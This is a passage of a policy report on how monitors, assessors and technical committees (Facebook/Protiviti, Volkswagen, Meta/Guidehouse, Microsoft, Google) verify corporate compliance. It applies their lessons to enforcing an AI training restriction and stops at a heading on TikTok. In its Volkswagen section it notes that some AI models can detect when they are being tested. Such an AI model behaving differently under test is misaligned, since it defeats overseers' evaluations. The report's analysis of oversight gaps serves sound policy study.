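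The new assessor was the consulting firm Protiviti. According to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*, Protiviti said it had not relied on management's assertions and had used principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government standards body, as its benchmark. Facebook wrote in its cover letter to the FTC that the assessor had "extensive access" and met the board committee four times in six months.

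Protiviti was much more critical of Facebook than PwC had been. It found that the foundations of a good programme were in place but that "substantial" shortfalls remained. The public still cannot see what those shortfalls were because the 230-page report is heavily redacted. Even the number of documents Protiviti reviewed is missing, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*.

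The new rules probably explain part of why Protiviti's report was tougher. Facebook paid both firms, so payment alone cannot explain the difference. But Facebook had just completely redesigned the programme Protiviti was assessing, and almost any assessor would find gaps in such a new programme after six months.

### The FTC's 2023 case and Meta's reply

In May 2023 the FTC ordered Meta, Facebook's parent company, to show cause why the agency should not tighten the 2020 order. The FTC alleged that Meta had not fully complied, and its questions-and-answers page cited the "gaps and weaknesses" that the assessor, Protiviti, had identified. The agency claimed that the worst of these presented substantial risks to the public. WSGR Data Advisor's *Round Three FTC Proposes Further Restrictions on Meta's Privacy Practices* (2023) noted that redactions made it unclear which gaps these were. According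 to *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors' Data* (2023), Protiviti's first report was evidently the source of many of the allegations. The assessor gave the regulator material for a case against the company paying it, which is decent evidence that it was independent.

One of the proposed changes was very close to a training restriction. Meta would not be allowed to make money from the data of users under 18 or use it to enrich its own models and algorithms, according to Fortune's *Breaking down the FTC's bombshell Meta accusations* (2023). Meta would also have to pause the release of "any new or modified product, service, or feature" until an assessor was satisfied with its privacy programme. This would give the assessor a power that corporate monitors lack, similar to a financial auditor's power to withhold a signature.

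JD Supra (2023) reported that Meta's head of communications called the FTC's proposal to modify the order a "political stunt" and promised to fight it. The company's 179-page formal response, Meta (2024), opposes any modification. The FTC's approach was unusual because this would be its third order from a single complaint more than a decade old.

The case had not reached a final order by January 2025. The latest entry that month on the agency's docket page, FTC's *In the Matter of Facebook, Inc* (2025), is the Commission's decision about its legal authority to modify the existing order.

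### Controls and particular datasets

An assessor with Protiviti's mandate could determine a good deal about whether a company has a working process for keeping minors' data out of its models. It would be less able to determine whether a particular model had trained on a particular collection of data, because it would rely on sampling.

Suppose the developer in the medical textbook case has 2,000 training datasets and a rule that a lawyer must approve each one. An assessor picks 25 datasets at random and asks for the approval forms. If a tenth of all the forms are missing, the assessor will very probably notice, since the chance of drawing at least one dataset without a form is about

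$$1 - 0.9^{25} \approx 0.93.$$

But if the pirated textbooks are all in one dataset, the chance that it is among the 25 is 25 in 2,000, or 1.25%. Even if it is, the assessor would be looking at a form rather than the data, and the lawyer may have approved the dataset under a harmless name without knowing what was in it.

So the assessor could honestly report that the control works even if the model had learned from the books. A review of controls is good at finding a process that fails often but is likely to miss a single bad dataset.

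Some of Gray's suggestions would help with that. She suggested mapping how personal information flows through a company, which is close to what an AI developer would call data provenance. She also pointed to a 2014 FTC case against a lender, Consumer Portfolio Services, whose terms gave the agency access to the outside monitor's staff and working papers. With that access, a regulator can at least see whether "testing" meant searching a storage system or interviewing the person who runs it.

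Facebook's effort to get Kogan's data deleted shows that written confirmation of deletion does not establish that the data is gone. In January 2016 Cambridge Analytica confirmed in writing that it had deleted the data and that its server held no backups. Kogan signed a certificate that June, and other recipients followed, the last in April 2017. The certificates were also meant to cover anything derived from the data, and the FTC later ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete models it had built. In October 2018 Facebook was still seeking a forensic audit to check whether the certificates were true, but the audit could not start because the British data protection regulator had the only known copy of Cambridge Analytica's systems.

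## The Volkswagen monitor after the emissions fraud

From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 585,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that cheated on emissions tests. Anyone could rent one and measure its exhaust, whereas Facebook could not easily check whether Kogan's data was gone, because the copies were on other people's computers. A university team measured the exhaust of Volkswagen's diesels, the fraud came out in 2015, and in 2017 the company pleaded guilty and accepted a monitor. A parallel settlement required new road tests of its cars, so the company underwent both a review of its management and tests of its product.

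### How the cars passed

American regulators certify a car partly on the results of a laboratory test. The car runs on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds, and instruments measure the exhaust. The Volkswagen case concerned nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog.

In a statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Volkswagen admitted how it had cheated. Around 2006, supervisors realised that they could not build a diesel engine that met the new American NOx limit and still attracted enough buyers. Engineers then wrote software that recognised the published speed schedules used in emissions tests. The car met the limit during tests but cut back its emission controls on the road, where NOx emissions sometimes reached 35 times the limit. A later version of the software also checked whether the steering wheel was turning,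 because cars are not steered during tests on rollers.

### The road measurements

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, paid for the study that exposed the gap. The award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The full results are in Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. (The lead researcher, Gregory Thompson of West Virginia University, is not Larry Thompson, the later monitor.)

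The team rented two diesel vehicles, got a third from a private owner and checked all three for fault codes. They put a portable analyser on board and drove up to five routes in California, usually twice each. The state's regulator, the California Air Resources Board, also ran two of the vehicles on its own rollers. The NOx limit was 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Test | Vehicle A | Vehicle B | Vehicle C |
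|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory rollers | 0.022 (half the limit) | 0.016 (0.4 times) | Not tested |
| Los Angeles highway | 0.614 (14 times) | 0.344 (8 times) | 0.048 (1.1 times) |
| Downtown Los Angeles | 0.989 (23 times) | 0.809 (19 times) | 0.070 (1.6 times) |
| Mountain road | 1.505 (35 times) | 0.671 (16 times) | 0.409 (10 times) |
| Downtown San Diego | 1.480 (34 times) | 0.675 (16 times) | No data |
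| Downtown San Francisco | No data | 0.815 (19 times) | 0.053 (1.2 times) |

The researchers did not name the makes, but the university later confirmed in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) that the two high emitters were Volkswagens. The team warmed up the engines before each route, so cold engines cannot explain the gap. Results from Vehicle C also showed that a diesel could stay close to the limit in ordinary driving.

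Still, vehicle C emitted ten times the limit on the mountain road, so one bad result does not prove cheating. Thompson and colleagues did not allege cheating. They suggested that vehicle B's catalyst might be too small, or that the vehicle might be saving the fluid that breaks down NOx, and they limited their conclusions to the three vehicles they tested.

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014, but regulators waited another 17 months for a true explanation. The California regulator, which "carried the torch" according to the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen replied with false explanations and offered fixes. Then the regulators threatened not to certify its 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 an employee, against supervisors' instructions, told California officials that some cars controlled their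 emissions differently when tested on rollers.

The regulators did less well when they relied on the company's answers. In January 2015 California refused to approve larger 3-litre diesels until Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi employees denied it in a presentation on 24 March, and California approved the cars the next day. Those engines also had cheating software. It reduced the amount of NOx-reducing fluid used on the road, which let Audi fit a smaller tank and leave more room in the boot.

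### Larry Thompson's two jobs

Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties and to spend three years on probation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The company had to propose three candidates for monitor, and prosecutors would choose one. Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general, became the monitor in June 2017, according to *Independent monitor*, a page of Volkswagen's 2018 annual report.

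As monitor, Thompson had to judge whether Volkswagen's compliance and ethics programme would prevent further fraud and environmental violations, and whether top managers were committed to it. He could rely on the company's own audits and tests if he trusted their quality. Under the agreement, he was not meant to investigate the original fraud himself. He had to report immediately any cheating software he discovered in a car still in use, but the agreement did not require him to examine engine software. The monitorship did not cover Porsche, although Porsche had sold some of the rigged cars.

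A civil settlement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third Partial Consent Decree* (2017), gave him a second job as "independent compliance auditor". He checked whether Volkswagen had carried out specific reforms, such as separating the staff who test cars for certification from the staff who develop them. Volkswagen had to publish his annual audit reports with confidential business information removed, while his reports as monitor stayed secret.

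Thompson's deputy for emissions and environmental matters was Benjamin Wilson of an environmental law firm, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Former U.S. Deputy Attorney General Larry D. Thompson and B&D Team Complete*. In *Former U.S. Deputy Attorney General Larry D. Thompson and Team Complete Monitorship*, Kilpatrick Townsend, another firm involved, described the team as experts in corporate fraud, environmental matters and compliance.

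The three-year term was due to end in June 2020. Prosecutors and Thompson added 90 days so that Volkswagen could finish testing its new measures, according to *Independent monitor* in Volkswagen's 2019 annual report. Thompson announced in September 2020 that the company had met its commitments under the plea agreement.

### Privilege and privacy law

In his first public report, in August 2018, Thompson disagreed with some executives' use of privacy rights and attorney-client privilege to withhold information about the scandal, according to Reuters' *Volkswagen's compliance monitor urges greater transparency* (2018). Some of the documents he received had passages blacked out.

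Privilege lets a company keep its confidential communications with its lawyers secret. Volkswagen had hired an American law firm in September 2015 to investigate the scandal, so lawyers held much of what the company had learned. Volkswagen had a legitimate reason to be careful about showing privileged papers to Thompson, because he was not its lawyer and opponents in other lawsuits might then have been able to demand them too. European data protection law was a separate obstacle because it restricts how a company passes on employees' personal information, including the names in their emails, especially to recipients outside Europe.

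Both agreements covered such disputes. If Volkswagen wanted to withhold something on grounds of privilege or "applicable law", it had to work with Thompson towards a lawful solution that satisfied him. Under the plea agreement, if they failed, he could require a written notice describing the material and the legal grounds, and prosecutors could then ask for the material themselves. The plea agreement set no deadline for resolving a dispute and named no judge to decide it. But Thompson had to tell prosecutors if he thought the company was withholding necessary information without just cause, and they could extend the agreement by up to a year or declare a breach. The civil settlement stated that foreign laws "shall not affect" Volkswagen's obligations, but this was of limited help because the obligation to give access already had an exception for applicable law.

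Volkswagen and Thompson seem to have resolved his objections to the redactions by negotiation. They had discussed the redactions repeatedly and meant to settle them before the next annual report, according to the Associated Press' *Monitor urges more openness at Volkswagen in wake of scandal*. By July 2020 a trade site, The Truth About Cars, was reporting in *Volkswagen's Dieselgate Concludes in the U.S* that Thompson's team had enjoyed "a wild amount of access". This is weak evidence and does not establish whether Thompson ever read the redacted passages, although he was presumably satisfied enough to certify the company.

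German prosecutors had seized internal investigation files from the law firm's Munich office, and Volkswagen went to the Federal Constitutional Court to stop them from reading them. The court dismissed the complaints on 6 July 2018 (Clifford Chance, *German Federal Constitutional Court permits prosecutors' review of internal investigation documents seized*, 2018). In Germany, privilege protects such files from seizure only within "narrow limits", according to *Federal Constitutional Court draws formal limits to the prohibition of seizure* (Herrlinger, Xylander and colleagues, 2018). The ruling did not give Thompson any new rights. Unlike the prosecutors, he could not seize documents and had only the access that Volkswagen had agreed to.

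An AI developer could raise both objections. If its lawyers had investigated who downloaded the pirated medical textbooks, it could claim privilege over their findings. If the prohibited data were patient records, privacy law might stop a foreign monitor from looking at the data whose removal the monitor had to confirm. Privilege generally protects communications with lawyers and not the underlying facts. Volkswagen could withhold a memo about an engine, but the engine's exhaust could still be tested. Privilege would likewise be a poor excuse for an AI developer to withhold storage logs or model weights.

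### Which remedy could have caught a repeat

The civil settlement required Volkswagen to road-test a third of its certified "test groups", families of similar vehicles, for each model year from 2017 to 2019. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could choose the groups. Volkswagen also had to hire an independent tester, who would test one vehicle from each of two groups every year on public roads, using its own methods. The vehicles had to be chosen at random from normal production, so the company could not prepare a special one. Volkswagen had to publish the results and could not claim that test methods or emissions figures were confidential.

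These tests were much more likely than Thompson's review to detect the same fraud again. All the cars in a group normally run the same software, so testing one car can reveal cheating in thousands. An assessor who samples approval forms for datasets lacks this advantage, because one clean dataset is no evidence that the next is clean. A road test also works even if people at the company lie about the software.

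The testing programme had weak points, though. Volkswagen could run the larger set of tests itself and would know in advance which groups EPA had picked. The independent tester had to cover only six Volkswagen vehicles in three years. Both sides acknowledged that American law had no standard for judging compliance from a road test, so a bad result would have started an investigation without settling whether the vehicle complied. Testing an AI model for a prohibited capability is similarly difficult because some models can detect when they are being tested.

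Thompson could have detected a repeat only if someone had told him or he had found a revealing document. Someone might well have told him. In 2006, junior engineers raised objections to the software with a supervisor, who told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught. A monitor whom those engineers trusted could have stopped the fraud before Volkswagen sold any rigged cars, years before the West Virginia team began its road tests. Documents were less dependable. In 2015, about 40 employees deleted thousands of files after a company lawyer hinted that an order to preserve records was coming, though Volkswagen later recovered many of them.

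The two remedies overlapped in one place. As auditor, Thompson had to check that Volkswagen carried out the road tests in the settlement, which he could do without measuring exhaust himself.

### Whether Volkswagen changed

Volkswagen adopted a uniform code of conduct and expanded its whistleblower system, according to the Associated Press (2020). Thompson's first audit report listed two violations of the settlement, both of which Volkswagen had itself reported. According to Volkswagen, his last report listed no new violations.

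This is decent evidence that Volkswagen carried out what it had promised, but much weaker evidence that employees would now refuse to cheat. The plea agreement asked Thompson to certify that the compliance programme was "reasonably designed and implemented" to prevent and detect violations, which is a judgement about procedures. Volkswagen had also stopped offering new diesel models in the United States, so it had little opportunity to repeat the original fraud there. Some reforms began before Thompson arrived. By January 2017 the company had created a board position for legal affairs and compliance and dismissed six people.

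Root Martinez, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, called Volkswagen a leading example of a monitorship that tried to change a company's culture. The civil settlement required Volkswagen to add a question about its integrity campaign to its annual employee survey. The survey could track opinion over time, but the company ran it, and the question was new, so there were no earlier results for comparison.

Her complaint that authorities appoint lawyers to fix engineering failures applies only partly here. Volkswagen's engineers understood the software, and some objected to it, but their supervisors overruled them and lied to regulators. A former prosecutor is a reasonable choice to monitor a company that failed in this way. The plea agreement required expertise in fraud and environmental law and "knowledge of automotive or similar industries", but no experience with engine software.

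Discovering the fraud required engineering skill. The West Virginia team had to know how to measure exhaust from a moving car, check the portable equipment against a laboratory and rule out a faulty vehicle. Their award was hundreds of times smaller than the cost of a typical monitorship, though it excludes what California spent on its own tests. A lawyer can lead a monitorship over a training restriction if someone on the team has the skill and authority to test the model.

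## The outside reviewer of Meta's housing-ad system

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta over how Facebook showed housing ads, and filed a settlement with the complaint. The settlement required an outside reviewer with expertise in "algorithmic fairness" to check every four months whether Meta had met numerical targets. The consulting firm Guidehouse became the reviewer. Its task was closer to verifying a training restriction than the work of the earlier monitors and assessors, because the targets concerned the output of a machine-learning system.

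The department alleged that Meta had violated the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing. Meta's software predicted which users would find an ad relevant, partly from information related to their sex and race. The people who saw an ad could therefore differ from those the advertiser had chosen, even if the advertiser had aimed it at men and women equally. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid $115,054, the largest civil penalty the act allowed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case.

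Meta also agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System" by the end of 2022 to even out who saw housing ads. If the U.S. Department of Justice had found the system inadequate, the settlement would have ended and the department would have taken the case to court.

### How the system changes who sees an ad

Whenever Meta has a space to fill on a user's screen, it runs an auction among the ads aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks the ads:

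$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}$$

The action rate is the estimated chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Meta usually sets the bids, within the advertiser's budget. Once a housing ad has been running for a while, the new system measures who has seen it and starts to raise or lower the ad's bids. A model trained on past ads predicts which change will bring the audience closer to the one the advertiser chose. The model receives a numerical summary of each potential viewer, but not the viewer's sex or race.

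Users report their own sex. Meta does not store their race, so it estimates race from surname and postal area using census statistics, and assigns a user to a group if the probability is above 50%. It then adds random noise to the counts for each group, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can work out one person's estimated race from the totals.

### Variance and coverage

An impression is one display of an ad. For each ad, Meta compares two sets of shares. The first is the make-up of the eligible audience, meaning the users who fit the advertiser's choices and saw any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Users who saw more ads count for more. The second is the make-up of the impressions that the housing ad actually received. Variance is half the sum of the differences between them:

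$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g \left| e_g - d_g \right|$$

Here *e* is group *g*'s share of the eligible audience and *d* is its share of the impressions delivered. Suppose the eligible audience is half men and half women, but men receive 40% of the impressions and women 60%. The variance is ½(|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10%. For delivery to match the eligible audience, a tenth of all impressions would have to move from women to men.

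Coverage is the percentage of housing ads whose variance is at or below a threshold. The ad in the example would count towards coverage at the 10% threshold but not at 5%. The two sides' letter to the judge (U.S. Department of Justice, 2023) set coverage targets that rose in three steps during 2023. The target for sex at the 10% threshold went from 80.6% to 90.2% of ads with at least 300 impressions.

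Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), its fifth report, covered May to August 2024. For ads with at least 300 impressions it gave these figures:

| Measure | Required coverage | Meta's figure | Guidehouse's recalculation | Guidehouse's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 93.7% | 93.5% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 86.1% |
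| Race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 83.8% | 83.0% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 63.7% |

Ads with more than 1,000 impressions had slightly higher targets, and Meta met those too. Guidehouse's recalculation matched Meta's figure every time.

### What Guidehouse could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse, the U.S. Department of Justice consented, and Meta paid the fees. The department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) allowed it to reject Meta's choice and name its own candidate, with the court deciding if they still disagreed. Neither side could propose a firm it had consulted about the case. A firm that had worked for either side on something else in the past five years was allowed, as long as that work was disclosed.

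Guidehouse started with a test on invented data. It made up 10 million users, with surnames and postal areas drawn from census statistics, and 10,000 housing ads for them to see. Meta ran this data through its own software, and Guidehouse did the same calculations separately.

Meta measures each ad's eligible audience from a sample of about 6,000 users, so Guidehouse checked whether the sampling favoured any group. Women made up 56.66% of both the invented audience and Meta's samples. The two firms' counts of users in each racial group differed by no more than about 0.02%. Guidehouse knew the correct answers, so the test could have exposed a faulty formula or a biased sampling method.

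But Meta ran its side of the test and knew that the data was invented. Volkswagen's cars had passed their laboratory tests because the software could detect a test. There is no sign that Meta did anything similar, but Guidehouse's test could not have ruled it out. The test also covered only the software that measures variance, not the part that changes the bids.

For the real ads, Meta gave Guidehouse a table. Each row held a scrambled ad identifier and the counts of potential and actual impressions for each group. Guidehouse put the counts into the variance formula, calculated the coverage and compared the result with Meta's report.

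Guidehouse could not check the counts against records of individual users, which it said were "not available". Because of storage limits, Meta kept the full list of the eligible audience only briefly and took its sample during that time.

### Why a difference of zero is weak evidence

Two people who put the same numbers into the same formula should get the same answer, even if the numbers are wrong. Suppose that men received 40% of an ad's impressions, but a fault in Meta's records put the figure at 46%. The variance would appear to be 4% instead of 10%, and the ad would pass at the 5% threshold when it should have failed. Meta and Guidehouse would both calculate 4% from the faulty counts, so comparing their results would not reveal the error.

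The match rules out arithmetic mistakes, a misapplied formula and a headline figure that contradicts Meta's own table. It also makes cheating harder. Meta would have had to falsify the counts for many ads, and the false table would have remained as evidence because the settlement required Meta to keep everything it gave Guidehouse until the term ended.

Guidehouse also depended on Meta for the list of ads. In a footnote to an earlier report, Guidehouse disclosed that the figures left out some housing ads that advertisers had placed in more than one special category. Guidehouse knew about that gap, but recalculating the coverage of the listed ads would not reveal other ads missing from the list.

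The same thing could happen in the medical textbook case. A developer could give its monitor a table of 2,000 training datasets with the number of textbook passages found in each, all of them zero. The monitor could add up the column and confirm that the total was zero without learning whether anyone had searched the datasets properly or whether the table left any out.

The table's worst-case column is more informative. Some of Meta's samples had been too small, and some impressions were missing from the counts because Meta did not know the user's sex or could not estimate their race. Guidehouse recalculated coverage, counting every ad with a serious problem of this kind as a failure. The largest drop was 0.8 percentage points, and Meta still met every target. A monitor of an AI developer could borrow this method by counting each dataset with incomplete records as a violation, but it only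 covers gaps that the monitor can see. If Guidehouse had applied it strictly, every ad would have failed, because Guidehouse could not check any of the counts at their source.

### Noise in the figures

The noise that Meta added for privacy made the figures harder to check. In the test with invented data, Meta processed the same ads 30 times with fresh noise each time. For the worst-affected ad, the variance ranged from 3.12% to 14.07%, so the same ad could pass at the stricter threshold or fail at the looser one by chance. Across all the ads the effect mostly averaged out, and the noise raised coverage for race by about half a percentage point among ads with at least 300 impressions.

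Meta gave Guidehouse a mathematical argument that the noise should usually increase variance, which would work against the company. In October 2023, Guidehouse found an exception that occurs when many ads sit just above a threshold. A year later, it found another that occurs when many ads have few impressions. It concluded that the first did not apply to Meta's real data, and it accepted the second because it came from a reasonable rule that no count could fall below zero. Guidehouse needed several rounds with the same system to find both exceptions, which is some reason to keep a technical reviewer for years.

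Imana and colleagues worried that Meta could blame noise for any discrepancy an outsider found. According to Guidehouse, the January 2023 agreement on the targets defined the noise settings, so Imana and colleagues may have been wrong to write that Meta had not told its reviewer how much noise it was adding. But the public letter to the judge omits those settings, so other researchers cannot account for them.

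### Buying ads to test the system

Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help by buying ads. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads, labelling one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and leaving the other unlabelled. Meta requires advertisers to declare housing ads, so the researchers instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product.

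The researchers took their audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which list race and sex, and balanced them between Black and White voters and between men and women. Meta tells advertisers where people saw an ad but not their race, so the researchers chose Black voters from some parts of the state and White voters from others, and inferred viewers' race from where they saw the ad. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20.

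The system worked. In all 18 pairs that measured race, it brought variance from above 10% to below 10%. In the 18 pairs that measured sex, variance was already below 5% for most ads without the system, so there was less to reduce.

This result has a weakness. The researchers could not see the eligible audience that Meta used as its baseline, so they estimated it from the average delivery of the ads with the system on. This method would make those ads look fairly close to the baseline even if they all leaned the same way. But the researchers also checked how many of their listed voters had matching Meta accounts. About 43% of the matched users were Black, close to the estimated baseline of 42%, which makes the result much more convincing.

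They also found a drawback that Guidehouse could not detect, because Meta gave it no price data. With the system on, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it. Nothing in the settlement prevented levelling down, which means evening out access by giving everyone less.

Meta could probably have avoided much of this cost. The researchers split the $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In the great majority of tests, these campaigns reached more people in each group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person.

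### How Meta could meet the target and miss the point

Imana and colleagues also criticised the metric itself, which counts impressions rather than people. Suppose the eligible audience is half men and half women, and an ad is shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Each sex receives half of the impressions, so the variance is zero, although 100 men and only one woman have seen the ad.

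Coverage has a similar problem because every ad counts equally, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. The researchers estimated how much this could matter from about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes size data. The largest 19% of the ads had 78.9% of the impressions. The target for race at the 10% threshold was 81% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions, so Meta could leave 19% of them uncorrected. If it chose the largest ones, and if housing ads vary in size as much as political ads do, Meta could meet the target while leaving nearly four-fifths of the impressions uncorrected.

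The researchers did not find that Meta had done this. Guidehouse already had the impression counts for each ad, so it could have checked whether the failures were mostly large ads. The researchers recommended such a check, along with separate coverage targets for ads of different sizes.

Part of this criticism concerns the settlement's aims rather than how well they were measured. The department had complained that delivery was skewed by race and sex, and variance measures that skew directly. Reaching fewer people at a higher price is a real drawback, but it does not breach the settlement. The loophole for large ads is more serious, because it would let the original problem continue while every report showed compliance.

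A badly chosen metric could weaken a training restriction in the same way. Suppose a court requires that a model be unable to recite passages from at least 99% of the 5,000 pirated textbooks. The developer could meet that target with a model that can still recite passages from the 50 most widely used textbooks.

### The case for the settlement

Facebook's managers had written the standard for its privacy assessments, but for housing ads the company had to negotiate the targets with the department. The court adopted those targets as an order, so Meta could not easily replace one that it was failing. Guidehouse's reports also gave the public the formula, the targets and the results, which let Imana and colleagues find the flaws in them.

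Experiments by Imana and colleagues suggest that the binding targets mattered. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) announced that Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but those categories had no published targets or outside checks. The researchers ran the hair-product ad under each label. Black users made up 60% to 65% of the audience with the system off, 55% to 60% with the job or credit label, and 43% to 44% with the housing label. The test used only one ad and three audiences, but the share fell much more under the housing label, the category covered by a court order.

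Guidehouse also had stronger rights to information than many monitors. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, Meta had to supply any information needed to verify compliance, and the court had "ultimate authority" over disputes. Volkswagen's plea agreement named no judge to settle such disputes.

Those rights had two limits. First, Guidehouse could give notice of a dispute, but only Meta or the department could take it to the judge, so the reviewer's access depended on the government's willingness to do so. Second, the settlement required Meta to keep what it gave Guidehouse but not the user-level records behind it, and a judge cannot order a company to hand over data that no longer exists. An order against an AI developer would need to specify at the outset which training records and copies of the model the developer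 must preserve for the monitor.

The penalties for missing a target were mild. After one failure, Meta had to explain the cause and how it would fix the problem. The formal dispute process could begin only after two failures in a row, and it could eventually lead to a court-ordered remedy.

### After June 2026

The settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the department appears to have announced whether it did, or whether Meta kept the system running.

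Public reporting seems to have stopped long before that. The department's page on the case lists five Guidehouse reports, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. Reports were due every four months, so there should have been three more by December 2025, but the page still listed only five. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* dates from January 2025, and the latest entry on Meta's own page about the system is from December 2023. The settlement's reporting rules did not require anyone to publish the reports, so Guidehouse may have continued its reviews in private.

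Meta's restrictions on targeting housing ads are no evidence that the Variance Reduction System is still on. In late June 2026 Meta still restricted advertisers from targeting these ads by age, sex and precise location, but it had already accepted limits on targeting in a 2019 settlement with a fair-housing group. An outsider could find out whether the system is still on by repeating the paired-ad tests. At $20 an ad, all 36 pairs would cost $1,440.

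## Source-code inspection at Microsoft and TikTok

Guidehouse had to work from a table of counts that Meta had prepared. Twenty years earlier, a court gave three software experts the right to read Microsoft's source code, the human-readable text from which engineers build a program. Such access is much better than most monitors get, but it helps only when the code contains the information they need, as it often did at Microsoft. At TikTok, whose new American operator promised in January 2026 to retrain the app's recommendation algorithm, most of that information is in the model's weights.

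### Three experts on Microsoft's campus

Federal courts had found that Microsoft illegally protected its Windows operating system monopoly. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002), a settlement, created a Technical Committee of three experts in software design and programming. Microsoft chose one member, the federal and state governments that had sued it chose another, and those two chose the third. Either side could object to a choice only if the person was ineligible.

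The eligibility rules excluded anyone who had worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the past year, or who had been an expert in the case. Members also could not work for any of these companies for two years afterwards. Microsoft paid them, as companies usually pay their monitors, but the governments approved the terms.

The committee had a permanent office on Microsoft's campus in Redmond, Washington. With reasonable notice, its members could interview any employee, copy any document and use any system that employees could use. They could also "study, interrogate and interact with the source code". If the governments agreed, they could hire their own engineers at Microsoft's expense. If Microsoft thought a bill was too high, it had to convince the judge. Root Martinez's complaint about lawyers overseeing engineering failures would not apply to this committee.

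Competitors could bring complaints to the committee, anonymously if necessary. This gave the committee leads from people who understood the software and had a reason to look for violations. Publishers could give a monitor similar leads in the medical textbook case.

The committee could tell the public almost nothing. Its members and staff signed confidentiality agreements, its members could not make public statements about their work, and its six-monthly reports went to the governments. The governments could not use its findings as evidence in court, and its members could not testify. If the committee found a violation, the governments had to prove it separately, but they had their own right to inspect the source code and question employees.

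Keeping the findings out of court may have made Microsoft's engineers more willing to talk. But if a court wants an expert to establish whether a model was trained on particular books, it would have to let that expert testify.

### How the committee found faults in the documentation

Much of the committee's work concerned communications protocols, the rules by which a Windows computer exchanges data with a server, for instance when someone logs in. Microsoft had to license these protocols to other companies so that their servers could work with Windows. The licence was of little use without accurate documentation. If a document described a number in a message as four bytes long when Windows sent eight, a competitor's server would misread everything after it, and the competitor's engineers might not know why.

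The committee's engineers found such faults by writing software from the documentation, as a competitor would, and testing whether it worked with Windows. They also compared the documentation with the data that Windows machines exchanged. They could check the documentation reliably because they could observe the protocol in Windows itself.

The documentation had so many faults that Microsoft agreed in 2006 to rewrite much of it. The protocol rules had been due to expire in November 2007, but Microsoft and the governments extended them to November 2009, along with the committee's terms, according to a 2006 court filing on the change. Microsoft also promised not to oppose another three years if the governments asked. The rewritten documents needed testing and correction too, so the parties extended the oversight again through a *Second Modified Final Judgment* (2009). The oversight ended in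 May 2011, eight and a half years after the original judgment instead of the planned five.

The original judgment let the governments seek an extension of up to two years if the court found a pattern of wilful and systematic violations. Because Microsoft consented to an extension in 2006, the governments did not have to prove such a pattern. An order against an AI developer could avoid relying on consent by keeping the monitor in place until the required work passes its tests.

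### Google's committee

Judge Amit Mehta ordered a similar committee in 2025, after finding that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search. It has five members instead of three, and their expertise must cover fields such as software engineering, AI and behavioural science, according to PYMNTS. They can see Google's source code and algorithms under confidentiality rules, demand documents and hire staff at Google's expense. They will also audit the data security of competitors that receive Google's search data.

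By the spring of 2026 the committee had started work, mostly on setting itself up. Mehta appointed its first three members in January, as MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026) reported. They did not start in earnest until 30 March because their contracts took two months to negotiate, according to the Justice Department's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026). On 27 April they demanded documents about Google's deals to supply search results and ads to other companies, and four days later Google produced some of them. Google had sent its first draft of an agreement on access to source code only in mid-April, and there was still no signed agreement on 4 May.

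Mehta later approved the last two members, a Yale professor and a technology executive (Courthouse News, *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*). Google had reportedly tried to limit members' pay and suggested that they work part-time (Tech Policy Press, *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*). In June the judge said that Google deserved more information about the committee, according to May (2026), *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*.

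Mehta made the judgment last six years partly because he expected the committee to take a year to set up. An AI developer could train and replace a model within that year, so an order to preserve the model and its records would have to take effect before anyone has agreed how the experts will get access to them.

### What TikTok's new operator promised

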